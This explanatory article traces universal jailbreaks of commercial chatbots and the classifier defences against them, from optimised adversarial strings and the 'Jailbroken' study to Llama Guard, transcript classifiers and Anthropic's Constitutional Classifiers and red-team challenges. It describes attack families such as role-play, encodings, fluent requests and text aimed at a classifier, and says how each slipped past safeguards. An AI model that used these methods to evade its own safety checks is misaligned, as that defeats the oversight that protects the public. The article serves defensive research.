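# Universal jailbreaks of commercial chatbots, and the screening of responses alongside prompts

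## What a universal jailbreak is and where a chatbot can be screened

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their makers want them to decline some requests, especially for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that makes a chatbot give help its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks are narrow, which means they extract one kind of answer and don't work for the next question. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in June 2026 that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.

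A universal jailbreak is one prompting strategy that defeats a chatbot's safeguards on most harmful questions in a field, so a person who has it can keep asking questions and getting answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Constitutional Classifiers* that this effectively turns the chatbot into a version of itself without any safeguards. Companies have responded by building automatic checks around the model, at first mostly on what users type and later also on what the chatbot writes back.

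### Two senses of "universal"

A "universal" jailbreak can mean a strategy that works on most of the questions in a field, or one that works on chatbots from several companies. The first meaning is now the usual one, and the second is more clearly described as working "across models". For example, a method that gets one company's chatbot to answer nearly every dangerous question in chemistry is universal, even if it fails on all other companies' chatbots. A trick that only gets one rude sentence out of five different chatbots is not universal, though it does work across models.

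A jailbreak's success on one chatbot is a poor predictor of its success on another. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested the same pool of jailbreaks on four companies' flagship models (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They found many universal jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the other two.

Testers also disagree about what counts as "most". Sharma and colleagues require a strategy to work reliably on the "vast majority" of questions in a field and to produce highly detailed, specific information. Timm and colleagues accept a success rate above 75% in at least one field. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* requires only that an attack work across "a range of malicious requests" on a given model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, refer to a majority of the target questions, and keep a separate category,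 the "high-risk vulnerability", for attacks that get answers to many, but not necessarily all, of the questions. A method that worked on 70% of questions would therefore be universal by one definition and not by another, so counts of universal jailbreaks from different testers are not directly comparable.

### Why breadth matters more than a single slip

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) draws on consultations with biosecurity specialists, who described the processes for building a weapon as long, prone to failure and dependent on skill, often with one or more bottleneck steps. Someone attempting this needs a lot of help, so a chatbot would add to the danger mostly by assisting over many interactions. Anthropic therefore did not design these protections to stop someone learning a single, commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent,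 although they often do.

A jailbreak's reliability matters more when a project needs many answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a project requires 20 separate answers and the attacker gets one try at each. With a jailbreak that works half the time, the chance of getting all 20 is about one in a million. With one that works 95% of the time, it is about 36%. Real attackers can retry, so the first figure understates the risk. But retrying helps a novice less than it might seem to. As Sharma and colleagues point out, non-experts usually cannot check a scientific answer themselves, so they need a method that is reliable as well as broad, and that gives detailed instructions instead of general knowledge. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's testing, likewise contrasted a one-off toxic remark with a "recipe" that someone can use repeatedly.

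How dangerous a jailbreak is depends on more than its breadth. Some jailbreaks make the chatbot perform noticeably worse, and Anthropic considers those unlikely to help a weapon-maker much. The argument from many steps also applies only partly to cybersecurity, where one answer can do a great deal of damage. In a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic counts breadth as one of four factors, partly because a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack. The draft still allows a higher rating for a narrow or unreliable technique if it has exposed, say, a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

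### The path of one request

If a user asks a chatbot for help with one step in making a chemical weapon, the company can stop the request, or at least notice it, in four places.

The first check is the prompt filter, known in research papers as an input classifier. A classifier is a separate model, or a small add-on to the chatbot, that scores text for harm and flags it above a set threshold. The prompt filter scores the user's input before the chatbot answers. If it flags the input, the chatbot writes nothing, which makes this the cleanest place to stop a request. However, this check also has the least information to use, because there is no answer to examine yet.

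If the request gets through, it reaches the chatbot, where the safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. This safeguard involves nothing outside the model, so the same model that interprets the request must also decline it. In its simplest form, a jailbreak is an attempt to persuade the model to comply instead.

If the model does start to answer, response screening, meaning any check on what the chatbot writes, can be applied. There are two main kinds. An output classifier judges the response without seeing the prompt, while an exchange classifier judges it together with the conversation that produced it. Seeing the conversation helps because the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. "Yes, that is correct" is harmless after a question about train times but could be dangerous after a question about a weapon. Both kinds can be full language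 models, but a linear probe, which reads the chatbot's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing), needs much less compute.

The last safeguard is account-level monitoring, which looks for misuse across many requests from one user or group instead of within one conversation. The company can then act against the account. Anthropic, for instance, has described an option to disable a tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. Much of this monitoring happens offline, after the conversation is over. Offline monitors do not have to keep up with a live chat, so they can use more computing power, and according to Anthropic they perform better than real-time classifiers. However, they cannot intervene right away. By the time a monitor flags the user, the user already has the answer, though the company can still prevent further ones.

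No single layer is reliable, so developers stack them. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* cites the International AI Safety Report's comparison of these layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in the next. Stacking helps only to the extent that the layers have different weaknesses, because a trick that fools both the model and the classifiers will still get through.

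These stops can look alike from the outside, but software developers who build on Claude can tell some of them apart. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* lists three cases. When a classifier cuts off a response, the developer sees a "refusal" label on it. When input fails a validation check, the developer gets an error code. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text.

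### Waiting for the finished text, or judging it as it grows

Chatbots normally display an answer while they are still writing it, so a company has to decide when to screen it. A company that says it screens the "whole response" may mean that its classifier waits for the finished text and judges it once, or that the classifier repeatedly judges everything written so far as the answer grows. The second approach, called streaming, allows the system to stop an answer midway.

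Most deployed systems wait for a complete prompt or response before checking it, according to *Predict, Don't React* (2026). This gives the classifier the most context, but the company must either hold the answer back until the check is done, leaving the user with an empty screen, or show the text immediately and check it in the background. The second option makes the chat feel fast, but a user may read a harmful passage before the filter reacts. Microsoft announced a filter of this type for its Azure OpenAI Service.

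Streaming avoids most of the wait. After every token, the output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built uses the text so far to score how likely the full response is to be harmful. If any score crosses the threshold, the system halts the response. The user keeps whatever has already appeared, so the protection depends on the classifier flagging harmful responses early and on the surrounding software then stopping them. When the researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with cash rewards for success, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the response.

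A compromise is to hold back a little text at a time. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups the chatbot's tokens into sentences and releases each sentence only after a classifier has checked it. The chatbot writes the next sentence while the classifier checks the current one, so the user notices a delay mainly at the start. An answer of 300 tokens in 15 sentences needs 15 checks, compared with 300 if the classifier runs after every token and one if it waits for the end.

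All streaming classifiers face the difficulty that a partial response is harder to judge than a complete one. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) found that classifiers trained on complete responses did clearly worse on partial ones. A classifier trained to judge partial text did about as well on it as its counterparts did on complete text. The paper notes that, at worst, a streaming classifier detects the harm only at the end of the response, which is no faster than waiting for the complete response before screening it.

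Screening a response as it streams also creates more chances for error, because one wrong flag at any point ends a harmless answer. Yu and colleagues compared two versions of the same open classifier, Qwen3Guard, on their own test set. The version built for finished text wrongly flagged 45% of safe responses at some point while they were being written. The version built for streaming wrongly flagged about 13%, but it was slower to catch harmful responses, flagging 37% of them by the end of the second sentence, compared with 52% for the other version. Their own system flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones, averaged over five test sets.

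### Scores, thresholds and false positives

A false positive rate of 7.41%, the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags, would almost certainly be unacceptable in a real product. At that rate, the classifier would flag about 74,000 of every million harmless exchanges. The rate would probably be lower in use, because test sets like these contain far more harmful and sensitive material than everyday traffic does.

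A company that runs a classifier has to choose a threshold for blocking, and a lower one catches more harm but also interrupts more innocent people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected it to frustrate users.

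The choice is hard because harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful (an invented figure), and a classifier catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000. Only 95 of its roughly 1,095 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

Catching the last five harmful exchanges would barely change that percentage, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to nearly half, because only about 100 flags would be wrong. This is why developers care about small differences in the false-positive rate. Before comparing how well different classifiers resist attack, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In live traffic, their final system flagged 0.05% of requests.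 The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues had added refusals on 0.38%. If both systems caught the same 95 harmful exchanges in the invented million, those rates would mean 500 and 3,800 flags, respectively.

A flagged exchange can be sent to a slower, more accurate check instead of being refused, so a wrong flag uses some computing power rather than frustrating the user. Monitoring repeated flags on an account can also help. If false positives occurred at random at a rate of 0.1%, a harmless user who sent 20 requests would have about a 2% chance of one flag, but only about a 0.02% chance of two or more. In practice, false positives are not random, because a toxicologist or a security engineer will set off the same classifier repeatedly for good reasons. Anthropic lets some vetted organisations apply for exemptions.

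The 95% catch rate in the example is an average over many different attempts. An attacker who finds an attempt that slips through can reuse it, and if it works on most questions in the field, a high average is no protection against that person. To find out how hard such a method is to discover, companies and governments rely on red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards in order to measure them.

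## 2023 and 2024: short inputs that worked on several chatbots, and the first filters

In early 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand and shared them online, and companies updated their models against the popular ones. Attempts to generate jailbreaks automatically had mostly failed. That July, Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that a computer search could find short strings of text that made chatbots answer harmful requests when added to them. Most of the strings looked like gibberish.

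### Strings found on open models

The researchers ran their search on open models, which anyone can download and inspect. They then tried the strings on commercial models, which they could reach only by sending text. The table shows how many of 388 harmful requests each commercial model complied with.

| Model | Request alone | Best single short string | At least one of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
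| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

No single short string worked on most of the requests for any of these models, so none was universal as the term is now usually used. One longer string was universal in this sense, because it got GPT-3.5 to comply with 79.6% of the requests. It was more surprising that strings found on open models worked on other models at all.

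A response counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt at the request, even if the answer would have been little use to a criminal. The researchers gave PaLM 2 eight tries at each request and counted a success if any of them worked, which raises its rates relative to the others. Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues suspected that this helped the strings work on OpenAI's models. If so, Claude 2's low rate is weaker evidence of its general robustness than it seems.

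In Claude's public chat interface, many of the requests produced no answer at all, apparently because a filter had checked the text before it reached the model. This did not happen in the version for developers. The researchers doubted that the filter would hold for long, because similar detectors for image-recognition systems had all failed once attackers designed around them. A reworded request also seemed to get past this one.

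The researchers warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. In replies to the *New York Times* (Metz, 2023), Anthropic said it was researching ways to stop such attacks and that there was "more work to be done", OpenAI said it was consistently working to make its models more robust, and Google said it would keep improving the guardrails in its Bard chatbot. WIRED reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each blocked the specific attacks in the paper but had not worked out how to block such attacks in general. Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the paper, sent the magazine new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard, and said the team had thousands.

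Newer models were harder to defeat this way. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a related automated method to search for strings that would get bomb-making instructions out of OpenAI's models. The strings worked 100% and 69% of the time on two versions of GPT-3.5, 8% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo and never on GPT-4o. The researchers cautioned that a different search might still have succeeded on GPT-4o.

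### Why refusal training left gaps

Also in July 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why refusal training fails.

They called one of them "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. An attacker can write a request so that refusing it would go against the rest of the model's training, and the model then sometimes answers. More data or a larger model would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the goals themselves.

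The other reason is "mismatched generalization". A model's refusal training covers a much narrower range of text than the rest of its training, so the model may be able to process requests in unusual formats or encodings that it was never trained to refuse. Larger models can be more vulnerable. GPT-3.5 could not comply with requests in one common encoding because it could not decode them, while GPT-4 could, and it answered some that it would have refused in plain English.

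To test these ideas, the researchers tried 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. They began with 32 requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, which the companies had used to inform their safety training. When the researchers sent the requests unchanged, GPT-4 answered one and Claude none. The strongest method overall got answers to 94% of them from GPT-4 and 81% from Claude, and for each request at least one method worked on each model. On 317 further requests, which the researchers had not seen while designing their methods, the same method succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude. By most current definitions, it was a universal jailbreak that worked across models. (The researchers checked whether answers were on topic, but did not grade their accuracy.)

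Training against known jailbreaks helped only with those jailbreaks. Claude 1.3 refused every role-play attack in the study, and even a harmless request in the same role-play format, but other kinds of attack still worked on it.

Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because the companies kept their models and training data private. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes it as a prominent hypothesis, but notes that researchers do not fully understand why particular jailbreaks succeed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for the mismatch between what models can do and what their safety training covers.

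The explanation also implies that if a filter is less capable than the chatbot it protects, the chatbot will understand some requests that the filter doesn't. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model. This is awkward for companies, because the main appeal of a filter is that it can be small and cheap.

### The first classifiers, and the appeal of checking the prompt

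OpenAI already had a small classifier of this kind. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, August 2022) described it a few months before ChatGPT came out. The researchers replaced the final layer of a lightweight GPT model with eight small scoring units, one for each category of unwanted content. The categories covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate scores for the most severe forms of some of these. None covered instructions for making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

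The hardest part was finding examples of unwanted content to train on. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, for instance, so people labelling random prompts would have spent nearly all their time on harmless ones. The team instead used the current version of the classifier to pick out texts that it scored as likely or uncertain violations, had people label those, and trained the next version on the results. About 40% of the texts chosen this way were unwanted content of some kind, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

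OpenAI offered the classifier to developers, who could run it on what users typed, on what the model wrote, or on both. Checking the prompt was attractive because the classifier had to read the text only once and could do so before the much larger model started work. If it blocked the request, the company saved the cost of generating an answer, and there was no harmful text to leak.

Markov and colleagues acknowledged that their classifier was weak on typos and on text that someone had altered to fool it. Only about 5% of its training examples were in languages other than English. An early version also confidently labelled the harmless phrase "black women" as hateful, because hateful training examples so often mentioned such groups. Adding 69,000 artificial examples reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. These weaknesses matter much more against someone looking for a jailbreak than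 in ordinary content moderation, where most people are not trying to get around the classifier.

### Filters for unnatural text

The strings that Zou and colleagues found suggested a different kind of filter, one that ignores what a prompt is about and checks only whether it reads like normal language. In September 2023, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested filters based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, it is

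perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If it gives every token 1 in 5,000, as it might with gibberish, the perplexity is 5,000. The filter blocks any prompt above a chosen threshold. A second version looks at the prompt in short stretches and blocks it if any one of them is too surprising, so that an odd string cannot hide inside a long, normal message.

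Both versions caught essentially all of the strings on five open models. When the researchers searched for strings that also read more naturally, those that reliably evaded the filters were too weak to be useful as jailbreaks.

The filter had a high rate of false positives. On average, the simple version blocked about 6% of ordinary requests, and the version that checked short stretches of text blocked about 9%. Developers of later classifiers aimed for about 0.1%. Jain and colleagues called losing one request in ten "untenable" and suggested sending suspicious prompts on to other checks instead of rejecting them. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that language models naturally assign low probabilities to computer code, web addresses and mathematics, which is one likely source of such errors. It also notes that the method can add almost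 no computation, since a model already computes these probabilities as it runs.

The deeper problem is that a perplexity filter looks for surprising text, not harmful text. Jain and colleagues set their threshold just high enough to let through every plainly worded harmful request in their test set, and left it to the model to refuse those. This works if attackers need gibberish, but the jailbreaks that people wrote by hand were usually fluent, as were many of those in *Jailbroken*. A request with a convincing cover story can be as unsurprising as a homework question. In Google's tests of malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads, the filter worked extremely well on unreadable text and poorly on readable text.

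*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that fluent, low-perplexity jailbreaks attracted more attention because many defences filtered out odd text. Scientific American reported that fluent jailbreaks also became quicker to produce once researchers began using AI models to write them, and that these jailbreaks worked on several companies' chatbots.

Filters that check wording still had some use. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted attempts to disguise a request's wording much better than attempts to disguise its purpose or to get around checks on the answer. But a filter has to assess what the text means to catch a fluent jailbreak.

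### Llama Guard and the separate judgement of responses

In *Llama Guard* (December 2023), Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta released a classifier that was itself a language model. They started from the smallest version of Llama 2, an open model, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns). They gave it a conversation and a written list of forbidden categories, and trained it to reply "safe" or "unsafe" and to name any category that the text violated. A developer could change the policy by rewriting the list, without training a new classifier.

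Llama Guard could classify either the user's messages or the chatbot's, depending on its instructions. Inan and colleagues believed they were the first to treat these as separate tasks. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is innocent, so a prompt filter should let it through, and only a check on the response can catch the problem. When Llama Guard classified a response, its input also included the question, which makes it an early exchange classifier.

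The researchers measured Llama Guard's accuracy with a score that combines the share of harmful text a classifier catches and the share of its flags that are correct, across all thresholds. A perfect score is 1. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses, while OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.764 and 0.769. This comparison gave Llama Guard an advantage because it was trained on examples labelled under the same policy. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's tool 0.856.

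The gap was much wider for guns and illegal weapons, a category that included explosives and chemical and biological weapons. Llama Guard scored 0.798 on prompts and 0.716 on responses there, while OpenAI's tool, which had no such category, scored 0.035 and 0.060. Of the 13,997 prompt-response pairs that Meta's team collected for training and testing Llama Guard, only 166 prompts and 222 responses fell into the weapons category.

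None of these scores measured how well Llama Guard resisted people trying to fool it. Inan and colleagues warned that, because Llama Guard is a language model, an attacker might be able to slip it instructions inside the text it was judging. They also did not promise good results in languages other than English.

### A classifier that read the whole conversation

In 2024, Wang and colleagues gave the available defences a much harder test. They reasoned that even if nobody could yet stop jailbreaks for all kinds of harm, stopping them for one kind might be easier, and they chose bomb-making.

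They also counted an answer as a jailbreak only if it contained accurate, specific technical information that was not already in the user's message, and enough of it for someone with no expertise to build a lethal device. People graded the answers, because a developer could have used an automatic grader as the filter and gotten a perfect score.

Refusal training did not meet this standard. The 321 published bomb-making jailbreaks that the researchers collected no longer worked on any model except GPT-3.5. But a fluent request that the team wrote by hand and adjusted slightly for each model got dangerous answers from each of the seven models at least 20% of the time, and from GPT-4o every time. The team then trained GPT-3.5 further on thousands of known attacks. The new versions resisted similar attacks but still failed on the handwritten request between 10% and 60% of the time, much as the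 mismatch explanation would predict.

The researchers' own defence was an exchange classifier, which they called a transcript classifier. It worked in three steps:

1. Software converted the conversation to capital letters and put randomly generated markers around it, so that the classifier could more easily tell the text it was judging from its own instructions.
2. GPT-4o worked through a checklist in writing. It looked for signs of manipulation, then for a dangerous question, then for dangerous information in the response.
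3. A simple program read the completed checklist. If any answer was "yes", or if the checklist was not in the expected format, the system withheld the response and sent a refusal. The format rule mattered because an attack that took control of the classifier would often garble its output.

To compare classifiers, Wang and colleagues asked what percentage of harmless requests each would have to block to stop every successful jailbreak of a given type. They considered a classifier broken if that percentage was more than 5%.

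| Classifier | Published jailbreaks | Automatically reworded requests | Handwritten fluent request | Text aimed at the classifier | Optimised strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, short instructions | 0% | 5.83% | 21.73% | 37.88% | 38.26% |
| Llama Guard 2, full instructions | 0% | 6.45% | 18.26% | 36.52% | 23.47% |
| Output classifier on Mistral | 0% | 0.35% | 96.39% | 30.68% | 100% |
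| Output classifier on Llama 2 | 0% | 0.25% | 6.08% | 65.09% | 30.56% |
| Output classifier on GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0.24% | 100% | not tested |
| Transcript classifier on GPT-4o | 100% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Only the two classifiers built on GPT-4o, by far the most capable of the underlying models, handled the handwritten request. This fits the argument that a filter needs to be about as capable as the chatbot. But that capability also made the GPT-4o output classifier easier to mislead, and it failed completely when the chatbot's answer included text designed to do so. The transcript classifier, which used markers and a strict format, still worked.

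The transcript classifier's 100% in the first column comes from a single jailbreak. It stopped 320 of the 321 published jailbreaks and consistently missed the other. Most classifiers give a score, so a developer can lower the threshold until the classifier catches a jailbreak it missed. This one gave only a yes or no, so the only way to stop the last jailbreak was to refuse everything. All of the simpler classifiers caught that jailbreak. The researchers thought that training their classifier on examples, instead of relying on written instructions alone, would probably have helped.

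They also invited people to attack the system through a website. Out of more than 3,000 attempts, six worked, and the team used them to improve the classifier's instructions.

The results are promising for judging the whole conversation, but they don't show that including the prompt made the difference. Llama Guard 2 was also given the prompt and did badly. The transcript classifier also had a stronger model, a checklist and protection against manipulation, and the researchers did not test the effect of the prompt on its own. The design would also have been expensive, since a leading model had to reason in writing about every exchange, and screening could not begin until the response was complete. However, the researchers assumed that attackers knew the classifier's instructions, which most real attackers would not.

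Three of the paper's authors worked at Anthropic. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, was the first author of *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper that used trained classifiers to screen both prompts and responses. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since protected Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 with several layers of safeguards.

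## 2025: classifiers on both the prompt and the response

The transcript classifier that Wang and colleagues built in 2024 was expensive and slow. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described a pair of classifiers that avoid both problems. They trained language models to classify text without writing out their reasoning, and one of the two scores the chatbot's answer while the chatbot is still writing it. They called the method Constitutional Classifiers because they made the training data from a "constitution", a list of what to block and what to allow.

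### From a written list to a trained classifier

The method has four steps:

1. People write the constitution in ordinary language. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed list includes school chemistry and cleaning products. It also includes harmful subjects unrelated to chemical weapons, such as fake IDs, which this classifier leaves to other safeguards.
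2. A "helpful-only" model, meaning one that has had no training to refuse, writes questions on all of these subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Language models and other software vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The developers train a language model on the results, mixed with ordinary harmless queries from a contractor.

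Markov and colleagues had struggled to find enough real examples of rare kinds of harm. Here a model writes the examples, so the developers can respond to a new threat by editing the list and generating more. They then have to retrain the classifier, which Llama Guard does not require.

The allowed list helped the classifiers catch jailbreaks as well as spare innocent users. When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples made from it, the classifiers became much less robust. This is probably because a classifier that confuses harmless chemistry with weapons needs a high threshold to keep false positives down, and more jailbreaks then score below it.

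### Why the system checks both ends

The output classifier takes only the response as input, so the elaborate wording of a jailbreak has no direct effect on it. If a jailbreak gets the chatbot to write dangerous instructions in plain language, the classifier can recognise them however the user asked. Sharma and colleagues expected this to work against many well-known universal jailbreaks, including the strings that Zou and colleagues found.

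But a response can be harmful and still look meaningless to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt, for example if the user has told the chatbot to answer in code. The researchers therefore trained the prompt filter to block both harmful requests and attempts to set up a code or otherwise disguise the answer. The prompt filter has no access to the answer, so each classifier was meant to catch what the other missed.

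The researchers later replayed a sample of prompts from their red-teaming against different versions of the system. About 14% succeeded against Claude with refusal training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. These rates are low partly because many attackers had changed the questions so much that even a helpful-only model gave a sufficiently detailed answer just 16% of the time.

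Neither classifier judged the question and the answer together, and Cunningham and colleagues later reported that examining outputs in isolation had left vulnerabilities.

### How the output classifier scores an unfinished answer

The prompt filter reads the whole input once and predicts whether the next words should be "harmful" or "not harmful". The output classifier must produce a new score after every token, so it uses a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state into a number between 0 and 1.

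Each training example is a complete response with a label y, which is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. After token t, the classifier gives p(t), its estimate of the probability that the *full* response is harmful. Training then reduces this total:

loss = Σ penalty( y, p(t) ) + λ × (loss for predicting the next token)

The sum runs over every token, which trains the classifier to recognise early whether a response will be harmful. For a harmful response, the penalty at each token is −log p(t), which is about 0.1 for an estimate of 0.9 and about 2.3 for an estimate of 0.1. For a harmless response, it is −log(1 − p(t)). The last term, with a weight λ that the developers choose, continues to train the classifier on ordinary language prediction, which helps to prevent it from fitting its training examples too narrowly.

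There is a complication. Once the system has stopped an answer it cannot take that back, so in use only the highest score so far matters. Training on the highest score from the start was unstable, because only one token in each response then influenced the result. Sharma and colleagues solved this by blending the two:

p(t) = (1 − ω) × score at t + ω × highest score up to t

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training.

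The researchers chose the scoring layer for responses because it made streaming simpler. A classifier that gave its verdict as a word, as the prompt filter does, was more accurate on responses too.

The researchers also checked how much harmful content leaked before the system stopped a response. From 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts, they took those the output classifier had flagged and cut each one off at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold. A language model judged 117 of these fragments harmful, or 1.17% of all the attempts.

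### Two months of invited attacks

Anthropic tested a prototype with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws). Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of about 800 applicants, and 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten CBRN questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The usual description, "over 3,000 hours", comes from the low end of this range. The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports of their hours, which may have inflated it.

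A language model graded each answer by checking for key details from a helpful-only model's answers to the same question. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest.

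The scores probably overstate how useful some of the successes were. Participants learned which of their answers had passed, and many exploited the grading by getting very long answers or by softening the question. However, they needed only half the full detail to be paid, so they had little reason to look for better answers.

The bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a commercial chatbot. The result showed that classifiers this strict could withstand a long attack, but left open whether a usable version could do the same.

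### The automated test, and what the protection cost

Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical pair of classifiers. These used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of allowed subjects and new thresholds, and covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested the pair on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, all aimed at the same ten questions. They reported that 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4% with them. No single technique in the set got answers to all ten questions.

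More than half of the prompts used techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data, so the classifiers were not just recognising techniques they had been trained on. But the researchers had chosen the thresholds to catch as many prompts in their jailbreak dataset as possible, within limits on false positives, which probably inflates the result. A fixed set of prompts also cannot adapt to the defence as a person can.

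The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the computation. The estimate was based on Anthropic's prices, the average length of 1,000 real exchanges, and the simplifying assumption that the output classifier read each response once, at the end. The average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average response about 600, so the input classifier read 97% of the text and accounted for nearly all of the added computation.

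The other cost is the much-quoted 0.38%. It is the difference in refusal rate, in percentage points, between Claude with the classifiers and Claude without them, on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from free and paying users of Claude.ai. That is about 19 conversations, too few for a statistically significant difference. Several things follow from this definition:

- It counts added refusals, whether or not they were mistakes, although nearly all of this traffic would have been harmless.
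- It leaves out the refusals that Claude would have made anyway.
- It applies to classifiers for chemical weapons alone. An improved version with the broader CBRN constitution had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on the same kind of traffic.

The classifiers affected chemists more than the average user. On 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the overall rate. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a very difficult science question set, but only 1.5% of those in an easier exam set. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors, so Sharma and colleagues thought the errors occurred mostly because the classifier lacked expertise.

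### The public challenge

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to anyone who wanted to attack it. Participants had a week to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. For the first five days, nobody passed all eight levels. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Sharma and colleagues judged their methods as follows:

| Participant | Universal jailbreak? |
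|---|---|
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova (a team) | Yes |
| Hunter Senft-Grupp | Borderline |
| Valen Tagliabue | No |
| Andres Aldana | No |

The borderline method needed substantial changes for some questions, and its user had to supply parts of the last answer. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

Outsiders found a universal jailbreak of this system within a week. The successful approaches included role-play, disguised wording, and encodings that got past the output classifier. The prompt filter was meant to cover the output classifier's weakness to encodings.

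Finding the jailbreak took a lot of work, however. Sharma and colleagues counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours between them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the 339 as the people who got past the first question, so "four out of 339" overstates the success rate among everyone who tried. Each winner needed at least 33 hours by Anthropic's estimate, and the average was 50. Even a universal jailbreak did not give instant answers to new questions, since participants who already had seven answers still needed at least three hours of active effort to get the eighth.

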